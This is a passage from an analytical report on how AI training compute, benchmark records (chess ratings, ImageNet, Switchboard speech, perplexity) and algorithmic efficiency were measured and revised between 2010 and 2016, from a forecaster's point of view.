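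The new rule also suits a reconstruction better because it ranks each system only against earlier ones. A forecaster can apply it on the day a system appears, if the system's training compute is known. Under the old rule, whether a system from December 2016 counted as large-scale depended partly on systems published in 2017 and 2018, so nobody could have applied it at the 2016 cutoff.

The estimated growth rate depends little on how many systems the ranking includes. Epoch AI tried every number from 5 to 20, and the rate stayed between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year. Epoch AI's documentation now uses the top five, while *AI Models*, the main page of its database, still gives the top ten.

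Limiting the data to one kind of system has a larger effect. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5 times a year from June 2017 to May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable models in general. Epoch AI thinks this is because language models started out small and then caught up with the largest systems of other kinds. The largest language models caught up around mid-2020, and their growth then slowed to about five times a year. The latest update's fivefold rate is based on data starting in 2020, so it leaves out the years of catching up.

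### Selecting early systems by later fame

A system could qualify as notable by having over 1,000 citations, but this rule relies on hindsight for 2016 as well as 2010. Citations build up over years, so a forecaster who applied the rule on 31 December 2016 would have missed most of that year's systems, however important they later became.

Sevilla and colleagues could not apply the rule well to recent systems either, so they used their own judgement to select systems from 2020 onwards. Their trend therefore combines older systems, many chosen because they had remained well known, with newer ones that the researchers expected to become important.

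Epoch AI's rule for including systems has also changed. The *Epoch Database Guide* still required over 1,000 citations in July 2024, as the main database page does now. The current documentation raises the threshold to 5,000 and adds other ways to qualify, including a training cost of over $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive system to date, whichever is greater. Epoch AI's staff can also add systems at their discretion.

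The cost rule can be applied without knowing which systems later became famous, but it selects systems by training cost, which is closely tied to the training compute that the trend measures. Few early systems cost a million dollars to train, so the rule probably adds large systems mainly in later years, which would make growth look faster. Record results seem a safer criterion because people know about them at once, but Epoch AI still has to decide which tests count, and a test can qualify through 100 citations or ten submissions, which may come later.

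Epoch AI's coverage is also uneven. In June 2026, its full database had 283 language and vision models from 2010 to 2018, and 2,337 from the years since. Epoch AI describes its coverage of the earlier period as fair but less thorough.

### Three systems across the vintages

Revisions are easier to follow for single systems than for trends. The table shows the training compute of three systems in exaFLOP (10^18 FLOP), as given in Nvidia's 2017 and 2018 slides, OpenAI's post, and Epoch AI's current chart.

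| System | Nvidia, 2017–2018 | OpenAI, 2018 | Epoch AI, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7 | 10 | 7 (101 layers), 10 (152 layers) |
| Deep Speech 2 | 20 | 21–26 | Not listed |
| GNMT | 100 | 6,900 | 6,600 |

The ResNet figures may differ because they describe different versions of Microsoft's network or because they assume different lengths of training. Epoch AI's value for the 101-layer version equals Nvidia's, and its value for the 152-layer version equals OpenAI's. But Nvidia used 22.6 billion operations per image in its earlier slide, which fits the 152-layer version. At that size, a total of 7 exaFLOP implies about 86 passes through the training data, while OpenAI assumed 128.

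For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI got 26 exaFLOP by counting operations and 21 from the hardware, so Nvidia's 20 is well within the uncertainty.

The GNMT estimates differ by a factor of about 70. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is probably within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 31. The GNMT gap is wider than even the factor of 31, which supports the suspicion that Nvidia and OpenAI were describing different training runs.

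Epoch AI's figure for GNMT does not independently support OpenAI's. It is 32 times the compute of the research run, so it evidently includes the same adjustment for production data. Sevilla and colleagues, whose data set became Epoch AI's database, drew on earlier collections and used OpenAI's methods. As with Moravec's computer prices, two series can agree because one is partly based on the other.

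Borrowing figures can also introduce errors. For some smaller systems, OpenAI gave only an upper limit on training compute, such as less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days for the first generative adversarial networks and less than 0.00045 for Word2Vec, a Google program that represents words as numbers. Epoch AI's chart lists these limits, converted to 5.2 × 10^17 and 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP, as estimates, apparently because "less than" was dropped. The error hardly affects a trend in the largest systems, but it makes these two look larger than the evidence showed.

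### The years 2010 to 2016 in the current data

For 2010 to 2016, the 2022 data gave a training-compute doubling time of 5.3 months, based on 20 systems. Epoch AI's chart now lists 68 systems for the same years, and an ordinary regression line through all of them gives 7.4 months, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 12.6 months. The older fit may have left out the large systems of 2016, but ending the series in December 2015 still gives 7.1 months.

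The slower rate probably comes from the many small systems in the newer list, since Sevilla and colleagues dropped those with unusually little compute. For late 2016 alone, the newer list includes several language models that used around 10^16 FLOP, less than the largest system of 2010. Compute for the largest systems grew faster. From September 2010 to September 2016, the record in the same list rose from 5.4 × 10^16 to 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, doubling every 4.3 months. Leaving out GNMT because of the doubtful adjustment lowers the record at the end of 2016 to 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP and lengthens the doubling time only to about 4.8 months.

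Every version still shows training compute growing much faster after about 2010 than before. In OpenAI's analysis, the doubling time fell from two years to 3.4 months, and in Sevilla and colleagues' it fell from 21.3 months to 5.7. The slowest estimate for 2010 to 2016 is a doubling time of 12.6 months, the upper end of the interval from the current data. That is still faster than the fastest estimate for the earlier decades, which is 17 months, the lower end of the interval for that period.

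The exact starting date is less certain. OpenAI put the change in 2012, the year of AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, because researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips and setting records with them. The choice barely affects the doubling time, which is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012, and their data show no sudden jump in either year.

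## Records of AI performance in 2010 and 2016

Forecasters had much better records of what AI systems could do than of the computing used to train them. By the end of 2010, several organisations had been scoring programs on fixed tasks for years, and by the end of 2016, some of those scores had reached or seemed to have reached human level. But each field kept its own records, and researchers later corrected both the scores and the human results they were compared with.

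| Record | What it measured | Period by the end of 2010 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish chess list | Strength of programs in games against each other | 1984–2010 | Up about 60 points a year, but flat since 2008 |
| Go ranks and handicap games | Strength against human players | 1980s–2010 | Up quickly since about 2006 |
| NIST speech tests | Share of words transcribed wrongly | 1988–2009 | Down on most tasks, with few recent tests of conversation |
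| NIST translation tests | Overlap with human translations | 2001–2009 | Hard to tell, because the tests changed |
| PASCAL image contest | Success in finding objects in photographs | 2005–2010 | Up quickly |
| MNIST | Share of handwritten digits misread | 1998–2010 | Down, with little room left |
| ImageNet contest | Share of photographs labelled wrongly | 2010 | Only one year of results |

### Chess and Go

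The Swedish Chess Computer Association, known as SSDF, played chess programs against each other on standard computers. It rated them on the Elo scale, which human players also use. The difference between two ratings gives the share of the points that the stronger player should win, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A player rated 200 points higher should therefore score 76%.

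The last list before the 2010 cutoff survives in a forum post by the association's chairman, Karlsson (2010), *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09*. The list covers 119,439 games and 311 entries, each a program running on a particular machine. Deep Rybka 3 led with 3213 points (margin of error about 25). The top rating had risen by nearly 1,600 points since 1984.

Much of the recent rise had come in a single jump, from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 in September 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead on a faster computer with four cores. The 2010 list also rates Deep Rybka 3 on the older machine, so we can separate the effect of the program from that of the computer. On the older machine it scored 3084, 164 points more than the leader of 2007. The faster computer added 129 points, or over 40% of the total gain.

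No program overtook Deep Rybka 3 in the next two years, and Karlsson was still waiting to test a new version of its successor. A forecaster who looked only at those two years might have concluded that chess programs had stopped improving.

Go programs were much weaker than chess programs, but they improved quickly after 2006 by playing out many random games to judge each move. MoGo beat a professional in 2008 with a handicap of nine stones, meaning that it started with nine extra stones on the board, and beat another with seven in early 2009. By 2010 the best programs had amateur dan ranks on internet servers. Dan ranks are for strong amateurs and professionals, while kyu ranks are for learners. Server ranks are useful because they come from games against people, but they depend on the server, the hardware and the time allowed for each move.

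### NIST's speech tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the main tests of speech recognition. It measured word error rate, which compares a program's transcript with a reference transcript made by people:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference

Harper (2011), in *Babel*, a presentation for a US intelligence research agency, gives a six-word example in which a program transcribes "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach". The program gets two words wrong and adds two, so it makes four errors in six words, an error rate of 67%.

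The same presentation reproduces NIST's May 2009 chart of its test history. The chart starts in 1988 and has a separate curve for each task, such as reading aloud, broadcast news and telephone conversation. A band at 2–4% marks the range of human error. Harper's copy dates from May 2011, after the cutoff, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page, created in December 2009, also shows a speech history graph. That page has changed since, so an archived copy would be better evidence.

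The chart shows curves rather than exact figures, so a forecaster would have had to find those in the reports on each test. For broadcast news, the lowest error rate was 27% in a 1995 pilot study. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that it fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. When programs did well on one task, NIST moved on to a harder one. Its 2007 test used meetings recorded with distant microphones, with up to four people talking at once. The lowest error rates on three sets of these recordings were 40.6%, 49.8% and 48.4% (Ajot and Garofolo).

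An average over all the tests in a given year would therefore hide progress, since the newest tasks start with high error rates. Following one task is also difficult, because the tests may stop. In NIST's main series, the last test on telephone conversations was in October 2004, and from 2005 the series covered only meetings.

People drew opposite conclusions from this history. In a 2010 post, the writer Robert Fortner argued that the accuracy of speech recognition had "flat-lined in 2001", as Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* reported. In the trade press, Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called the post "poorly informed". The same year, Matt Thompson of National Public Radio predicted that automatic transcription would soon be fast, free and decent, according to Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?*

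Fortner was right that programs remained well short of human accuracy on conversation. But regular tests ended in 2004, so the record may have missed later drops in error rates. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft reported a large improvement on telephone conversations using deep neural networks, too late for forecasters in 2010 to use.

### Translation, photographs and digits

NIST also tested machine translation. An archived copy of NIST's *Benchmark Tests* from September 2008 lists these tests as ongoing since 2001. The main measure was BLEU, which is based on how many short word sequences in a program's translation also appear in human translations of the same text. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

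BLEU scores from different years are hard to compare because NIST kept changing the test texts. Google had the best Arabic-to-English score in both 2005 (0.51) and 2006 (0.43), so translation would have appeared to get worse on a forecaster's plot of the winning scores. The 2005 test used news agency reports, and the 2006 test added transcribed broadcasts and newsgroup posts.

The PASCAL contest, which ran from 2005 to 2012, tested whether programs could recognise and locate everyday objects in photographs. From 2007 it used the same 20 kinds of object, including people, cars and cats. The best score for locating them, which combines how many objects a program finds with how often it is right, rose from about 17% in 2007 to 37% in 2010. A forecaster at the end of 2010 would have seen rapid progress, but the score rose only to 41% in 2011 and stayed there in 2012.

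MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had the opposite problem, since there was almost no room left for improvement. Error rates on its 10,000 test digits had fallen from 0.7% in 1998 to 0.35% in 2010, a record Cireşan and colleagues set using a graphics card. Their result was an important demonstration of what more computing could do, but the previous record was 0.39%, so they misclassified only four fewer digits.

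### What had changed by 2016

By 2016 the most closely watched record came from the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matched the official label. The table gives the winning results among entries that used no extra training data.

| Year | Top-5 error | Reduction from the year before |
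|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% |

Articles often give an error rate of 15.3% for AlexNet, which won in 2012, but its developers got that result by also using photographs from outside the contest's training set. Including it in this table would mix two kinds of entry. It would have little effect on the six-year trend but would exaggerate the improvement in 2012.

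At the end of 2011, forecasters had only two results from the contest, with a modest improvement between them. By the end of 2016 there were seven results, and the error rate had halved about every 1.9 years. It had fallen by about 25 percentage points to 3%, which left little room for further improvement.

Speech recognition had also started improving again. On Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers, IBM reported an error rate of 8.0% in May 2015 and 6.6% the next year. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 6.2% in September 2016 for a combination of several networks and 6.9% for the best single network. In October the same researchers reported 5.9%.

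These figures come from a test set that NIST released in 2000, so the record kept growing after the official contests on telephone speech ended. But reusing the same recordings also gave developers years to adjust their systems to them.

Atari games provided another record, this time for programs that learn by trial and error. Researchers released a standard set of the games in 2012, and DeepMind published results on seven of them in 2013 and 49 in 2015. To compare games with different scoring systems, they put each result on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%:

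human-normalised score = (program − random play) ÷ (tester − random play) × 100%

A program's mean score can be far above its median, because it can score thousands of percent on a few games and almost nothing on others. In late 2016 DeepMind reported a mean of 880% for a new system, but the system did not necessarily play every game better than a person.

Scores also depend on the test conditions. In 2015 DeepMind researchers reported a median of about 94% for DQN, their earlier program, when games began in the usual way after a short random pause, and about 48% when games began from points that human players had reached. The second test checks whether a program can handle unfamiliar situations rather than repeat a memorised sequence of moves. A forecaster could have taken either figure from the literature, so a ledger needs to record the starting rule along with the score.

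### Perplexity

Language models had a less famous record. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text, and perplexity measures how badly the text surprises it:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln(probability given to each actual word))

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives every actual word a probability of 1/50, its perplexity is 50, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

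The usual test was the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The record perplexity for a single model was 78.4 in September 2014, and Zoph and Le's program for designing networks lowered it to 62.4 in November 2016. On a much larger collection, Google researchers lowered the single-model record from 51.3 to 30.0 in February 2016. The two series can't be joined, because perplexity depends on the text and the vocabulary size.

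Many researchers cared about perplexity mainly as a step towards something else, such as better speech recognition. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) tested a series of language models in a speech recognition system. From the simplest model to one of the most advanced, perplexity fell 33%, from 75.5 to 50.5, while the word error rate fell 21%, from 8.6% to 6.8%. At one step, perplexity fell from 57.4 to 51.4 with no change in the error rate. Forecasters therefore couldn't judge how useful language models were becoming from perplexity alone.

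### One list in time and two too late

A web page by the researcher Rodrigo Benenson was the closest thing to a shared record of computer vision performance. It ranked published results on several image collections, including MNIST and ImageNet, and linked to the papers. Benenson last updated it in February 2016, so it belongs in the narrow information set for that year but doesn't cover the last ten months.

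The first broad collections came out after the cutoff. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published its AI progress data in June 2017, with results for games, vision, speech and language. Some of the vision data came from Benenson's page. The first AI Index, an annual report from a group based at Stanford University, followed in November 2017.

Most of the results for earlier years in both collections were already public in 2016. A forecaster could have compiled something similar then, so the reconstructed series belongs in the wider information set. The collections themselves should stay out of the vintage, because their compilers also chose which tasks to include and which human results to show for comparison.

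### How human error on Switchboard moved

The best example of a corrected record is the human error rate on Switchboard. Researchers had long cited a figure of 4% from a 1997 review. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues found that the review attributed this figure to a "personal communication", and they could not trace it to any study.

Microsoft's researchers measured the human error rate in transcribing speech themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers added the test recordings without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's program had error rates of 5.9% and 11.1%, so the researchers announced that it had reached human parity.

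On Switchboard, the program made only about a dozen fewer errors than the transcribers in more than 21,000 words, a difference of about 0.06 percentage points. Later papers give the program's error rate as 5.8%, but the October 2016 version of the paper gives 5.9%, so the 2016 vintage should use 5.9%.

IBM doubted the human result and ran its own study in March 2017. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that three experienced transcribers each spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of speech, and that a fourth then checked their work. After checking, the best transcript had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's program had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so by this standard no program had matched human transcribers on either set.

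The two studies' human error rates on Switchboard are closer than they appear from the headline figures. Before the final check, IBM's three transcribers averaged 5.7%, close to Microsoft's 5.9%. After it they averaged 5.3%, and IBM used the best of the three as its standard. Both standards are reasonable, but Microsoft measured professionals doing ordinary work, while IBM measured the most accurate of several people working with unusual care.

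Choosing the best transcriber doesn't fully explain the gap on CallHome, since even IBM's worst unchecked transcript had an error rate of 8.7%. Microsoft's transcribers left out 6.5% of the words, which is almost as high as the total error rate of IBM's best transcript. They omitted "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times in IBM's best transcript. Xiong and colleagues suggest that professionals may skip words because they are unsure of them or to save time.

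In August 2017 Microsoft reached a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching the human error rate that IBM had measured. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) notes that IBM's transcribers listened more times and could hear the context of each remark, while Microsoft's worked from short, separate clips. The date of human parity therefore depends on which company's human error rate is used.

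| Human standard on Switchboard | When public | First program known to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, from the 1997 review | 1997 | None by June 2022, when the best published result was 4.3% |
| 5.9%, Microsoft's transcribers | October 2016 | Microsoft, October 2016 |
| 5.1%, IBM's best transcriber | March 2017 | Microsoft, August 2017 |

The accuracy of a forecast would have depended on which human standard it used. The error rate fell from 8.0% in May 2015 to 5.9% in October 2016, or by about 19% a year. If that rate had continued, programs would have reached one human standard, 5.1%, in about June 2017, two months before Microsoft did. They would have reached another, 4%, in about August 2018, but the best published result was still above 4% nearly four years later.

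The 2016 data should include the older 4% figure and Microsoft's 5.9%, but not IBM's 5.1%. Forecasters who accepted Microsoft's claim at the end of 2016 were relying on the only careful measurement available for this test, although they could have noticed that 5.9% was well above the 2–4% band on NIST's chart.

None of these dates shows when programs could transcribe ordinary conversation as well as people, because the programs were tested mostly on voices they had been trained on. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training recordings, some of them in as many as eight conversations.

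### Errors in the reference transcripts

The transcripts used to score the programs also contained mistakes. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to check the reference transcripts against the recordings. Most of the linguist's changes undid an automatic step that had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am" even when the speaker had said "I'm".

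Correcting the transcripts lowered the measured error rate of an IBM research program from 4.4% to 2.7%. Fairer scoring rules for hesitations, contractions and sounds such as "uh-huh" lowered it further, to 2.3%. Two paid human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% on the corrected version. The program had the advantage of receiving recordings already cut into separate remarks, while the people worked from whole conversations. But the linguist who made the corrections could consult the human transcripts and not the programs' output, which if anything favoured the people.

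The corrections also change the trend. Faria and colleagues tested six programs whose original error rates ranged from about 4% to 12%, and correcting the transcripts lowered each rate by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points. Because the amount of false error is roughly constant, it makes up a much larger share of a 4% error rate than of a 12% one.

They did not rescore the programs of 2015 and 2016. If about two percentage points of those programs' errors were also false, the error rate fell from 6.0% to 3.9% rather than from 8.0% to 5.9%, and was halving every 27 months instead of every 39. A forecaster using the original scores would have underestimated how fast speech recognition was improving, and might have mistaken errors in the transcripts for a limit of the technology.

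### ImageNet's single human standard

Most comparisons of AI with human performance on ImageNet after 2014 used only the error rate of one person, the researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2014 he practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more with five guesses each, and had an error rate of 5.1%. A second person practised on 100 photographs, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%.

By Karpathy's standard, programs passed human level in February 2015, when Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.9%. By the second person's standard, they had passed it in 2013, but nobody could have known this until the human results came out a year later. Chance also makes the February 2015 date uncertain. With 1,500 photographs, the 95% interval around Karpathy's error rate is about 4.0% to 6.2%, so Microsoft's 4.9% was not reliably better than his rate, but the winning 3.6% later that year was.

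The hardest part of the task for people was telling apart more than a hundred breeds of dog, which is a poor test of everyday vision. In 2020 Shankar and colleagues tested five people who had trained for much longer, and accepted any correct label when a photograph showed several things. They found that only the newest programs of 2020 matched the best of the five, and that people were still better at recognising inanimate objects. Their measure allowed only one guess per photograph, so it doesn't show that the 2015 comparison was miscalculated, but anyone who thinks it is the better test would date human parity to 2020 instead of 2015.

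Some of the official labels are also wrong. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues used software to find suspicious labels in well-known test collections and asked people to check them. They estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, a public set of 50,000 test photographs, were wrong. That 6% can't be subtracted from the contest error rates, because a program with five guesses can often include the wrong official label along with the right one. But labeling errors make small differences near the end of the series, such as between 3.6% and 3.0%, hard to interpret.

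The same check found 15 wrong labels among MNIST's 10,000 test digits, so up to 15 of the 35 errors in the 2010 record may have been correct answers. Researchers have also run old image networks on newly collected photographs, but forecasters in 2010 and 2016 did not have those scores.

### Revisions to chess ratings

Chess ratings changed for a different reason, since each rating depends on the others in the list. SSDF tied its list to human ratings by having computers play some games against people, and sometimes shifted the whole list when the computers' ratings seemed too high. SSDF cut all ratings by about 180 points in several steps between 1985 and 1989, and by another 100 in 2000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*.

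A cut of this kind leaves the gaps between ratings within a list unchanged, but ratings published before and after it can't be compared directly. On today's scale, the leading rating rose from 2594 in 1999 to 2607 in 2000, whereas the lists published at the time show a fall of nearly 90 points. Comparing first releases of economic output leads to the same mistake, and the remedy in both cases is to measure growth within one vintage of the data.

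Some chess enthusiasts thought that shifting every rating by the same amount was the wrong correction. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that games between programs exaggerate the differences between them, because programs share similar strengths, such as short-range tactics. A slightly better program therefore beats a weaker one more often than their results against people would predict. If so, the top ratings were too high and the bottom ones too low, and the list overstated the rate of progress against human players.

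Ratings also changed as more games were added. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) gives Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3194 on the same computer as in 2010, which is 19 points lower. That drop is within the original margin of error, but the top eight entries of 2010 all fell, by 12 to 22 points, while some weaker ones rose, such as Chess Tiger 2007, which gained 31.

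These revisions hardly affect the trend from 2010 to 2016. Komodo 9.1, the leading program of 2016, was rated 3366 at the time, 153 points above Deep Rybka 3's rating in 2010. In the 2020 list, the gap between the two is 144 points. Ratings were flat for some years after 2008 but later rose again. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) includes the first program to pass 3600, though on newer hardware.

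### Which record to follow

A forecaster's view of AI progress depended heavily on which record they chose. The table compares four records available at the end of 2016, each over the period for which comparable figures appear above.

| Record | Earlier result | Later result | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-5 error | 28.2% (2010) | 3.0% (2016) | Halved every 1.9 years |
| Switchboard word error | 8.0% (May 2015) | 5.9% (October 2016) | Would halve every 3.2 years |
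| Penn Treebank perplexity | 78.4 (September 2014) | 62.4 (November 2016) | Would halve every 6.6 years |
| Leading chess rating | 3213 (2010) | 3366 (2016) | Up about 26 points a year |

These rates have no common unit, so we can't conclude from the table that vision improved three times as fast as language. Even a single record can look fast or slow depending on the measure. ImageNet's top-5 error fell by 89%, while accuracy, which is the same information, rose by 35%, from 71.8% to 97.0%. Penn Treebank perplexity fell by 20%, but its logarithm, the quantity language models are usually trained to reduce, fell by only 5%.

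Chess had been the most popular measure of machine intelligence for decades, and its long, regular record made it attractive to forecasters. But after 2010 that record would have suggested slow progress, partly because SSDF kept testing on the same computer until 2017, whereas the earlier rise of 60 points a year had come partly from faster hardware.

In hindsight, perplexity seems to be the record forecasters should have followed, since modern chatbots grew out of language models. The 2010 data even included an early sign of progress. In September of that year, Mikolov and colleagues reported that a combination of neural networks could halve perplexity compared with a standard language model and cut the word error rate on a speech test by about 18%. Without already knowing how important language models would become, a forecaster would have seen a useful component for speech recognition rather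 than a major result.

Choosing perplexity to test 2010 forecasts therefore introduces hindsight, even if every number is genuine. ImageNet raises the same problem. It is now the standard example of progress after 2010, but at the end of that year it was a new contest with a single set of results. PASCAL was established and improving fast. A forecaster who followed PASCAL would have expected rapid progress, been disappointed in 2011 and 2012, and missed AlexNet's victory in ImageNet.

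The fairest choice for 2010 is to include every record with several years of results by then, even those that later stalled or closed, and to treat ImageNet as a starting point without a trend. For 2016, ImageNet, Switchboard, chess and Atari clearly belong among the records that people followed. Perplexity also belongs, because researchers reported it regularly, but giving it more weight than the others would require a reason that someone had stated by the end of 2016.

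## Estimates of algorithmic progress

The performance records in the last section reflect both better methods and bigger computers. To measure algorithmic progress separately, an analyst can choose a result, such as a given accuracy on a test, and track how much computation successive methods need to reach it.

Suppose a method from 2012 needs 800 units of computation to label 80% of a set of photographs correctly, and a method from 2016 needs 100. The computation needed has halved three times in 48 months, or once every 16 months.

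If developers in 2016 also used 50 times as much computing, they could get results that would have taken 400 times as much with the old method. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute.

### Speed-up histories available in 2010

Forecasters in 2010 had measurements of algorithmic progress for optimisation software, which solves planning problems such as scheduling factory production. In a May 2010 lecture, Robert Bixby of the software company Gurobi compared versions of one program released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on the same hardware. A 2009 talk by the mathematician Martin Grötschel included a production-planning problem that programs solved about twice as fast every year from 1988 to 2003. His rates compound to a gain of about 44,000-fold over those 15 years.

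*Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a 2010 report in which the US president's science advisers generalized from such cases, writing that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors.

Chess programs offered a rougher measure. Chess enthusiasts use a rule of thumb that doubling a processor's speed adds about 60 points to a program's rating. By that rule, Deep Rybka 3's 164-point gain on unchanged hardware was equivalent to 2.7 doublings, or nearly seven times the speed.

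None of these histories covered programs that learn from data.

### Grace's six domains

The main compilation available in 2016 was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which cites both Bixby's lecture and Grötschel's talk. MIRI (2013) announced it on 2 August, and the surviving copy has a last-modified date of 9 December 2013, so either version belongs in the narrow information set for 2016.

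Grace gathered existing data on satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Where hardware had changed, she estimated how much of the improvement came from hardware and credited the rest to algorithms. She found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, which is the ratio Brundage cited. The data on chess, Go and physics simulations fitted a roughly even split, while some optimisation programs doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware. She couldn't tell how much hardware had contributed to progress in factoring.

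Grace warned that the areas with good records may be the ones that improved fastest. For satisfiability, the measured rate of progress depended heavily on which problems were used. Programs improved by only 5 to 15% a year in regular competitions, but in a set of problems that a researcher had picked to illustrate progress, the time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001.

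The ratio of 50 to 100% is also hard to use in a forecast because it has to be combined with a rate of hardware progress. If we read it as a ratio of growth rates and assume that computing per dollar grows tenfold every four years, the rate on AI Impacts' 2015 page, algorithms halve the computation needed every 14 to 29 months. If we assume tenfold growth every 12 years, which a forecaster could have worked out from graphics chips, the halving takes 43 to 87 months.

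The report contains little information about neural networks because its machine learning data are accuracy scores with no record of the computation used. For example, the best accuracy in parsing sentences rose from 90% in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008, though the tests weren't directly comparable. These figures don't show how much computation a 2008 program would have needed to match the 1992 result. Grace concluded that progress in percentage accuracy diminished steeply in many areas of machine learning.

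AlexNet's victory appears only in an email from the neural network researcher Yann LeCun, which he attributed largely to running an established method very efficiently on graphics chips. AI Impacts later added a note to its summary of the report that progress in machine learning seemed to have sped up by 2017.

### Sixteen image networks

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, provided the missing measurement of algorithmic efficiency for image recognition. They trained 16 networks, mostly from public code, until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, and counted the operations each needed.

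The table gives their results for ten of the networks. They label the totals as teraflop/s-days, but the numbers are only correct if the unit is 10^15 add-multiplies. This doesn't affect the ratios.

| Network | Year public | Computation to match AlexNet (10^15 add-multiplies) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 266 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 368 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 61 | 4.3 |
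| ResNet-18 | 2015 | 98 | 2.7 |
| SqueezeNet | 2016 | 73 | 3.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 83 | 3.2 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 11 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 6 | 44 |

The computation needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Ten of the 16 networks were public by the end of 2016, so a forecaster could have measured part of this trend then. GoogLeNet, the most efficient of the ten, cut the computation 4.3-fold in two years, a halving every 11 months. But no network in the sample beat it in the next two years, so measuring to December 2016 gives a halving every 24 months.

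Even the 4.3-fold gain depends on choices made in 2020. Hernandez and Brown changed the training schedule so that adjustments to the network shrank smoothly instead of in steps. Under the usual schedule, many networks reached the target at the 31st pass, when the first step came. The change often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold. GoogLeNet needed eight passes under the new schedule, and if it had needed 31, its gain would have been only 1.1-fold. A forecaster who ran the experiment with ordinary settings in 2016 might have found almost no progress.

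The same paper reports faster gains in translation. The Transformer, a 2017 network design that underlies most current language models, needed 61 times less computation than a 2014 system to translate equally well. The computation required therefore halved every six months. Nobody could have measured this gain by the 2016 cutoff, because the Transformer wasn't yet public.

Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated progress because it measures gains only after some system has reached the target accuracy. It therefore leaves out the advances that let AlexNet reach that accuracy.

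### Language models

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a rate from published results instead of new training runs. They used about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each one's perplexity, size, amount of training data and date. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

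Effective parameters are the actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate, and effective data is defined the same way. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 20 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 7.5 months, since 1/20 + 1/12 = 1/7.5.

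Their main result is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency, although they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

Some of these models were public by 2016, as were the Penn Treebank scores, so a forecaster could have tried a similar fit. It would probably have given a slower rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found a much longer halving time before the start of 2017 than after, though they don't regard this as strong evidence of a speed-up. The method also relies on hindsight, because its formula builds on a 2022 paper.

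### How the rate depends on scale

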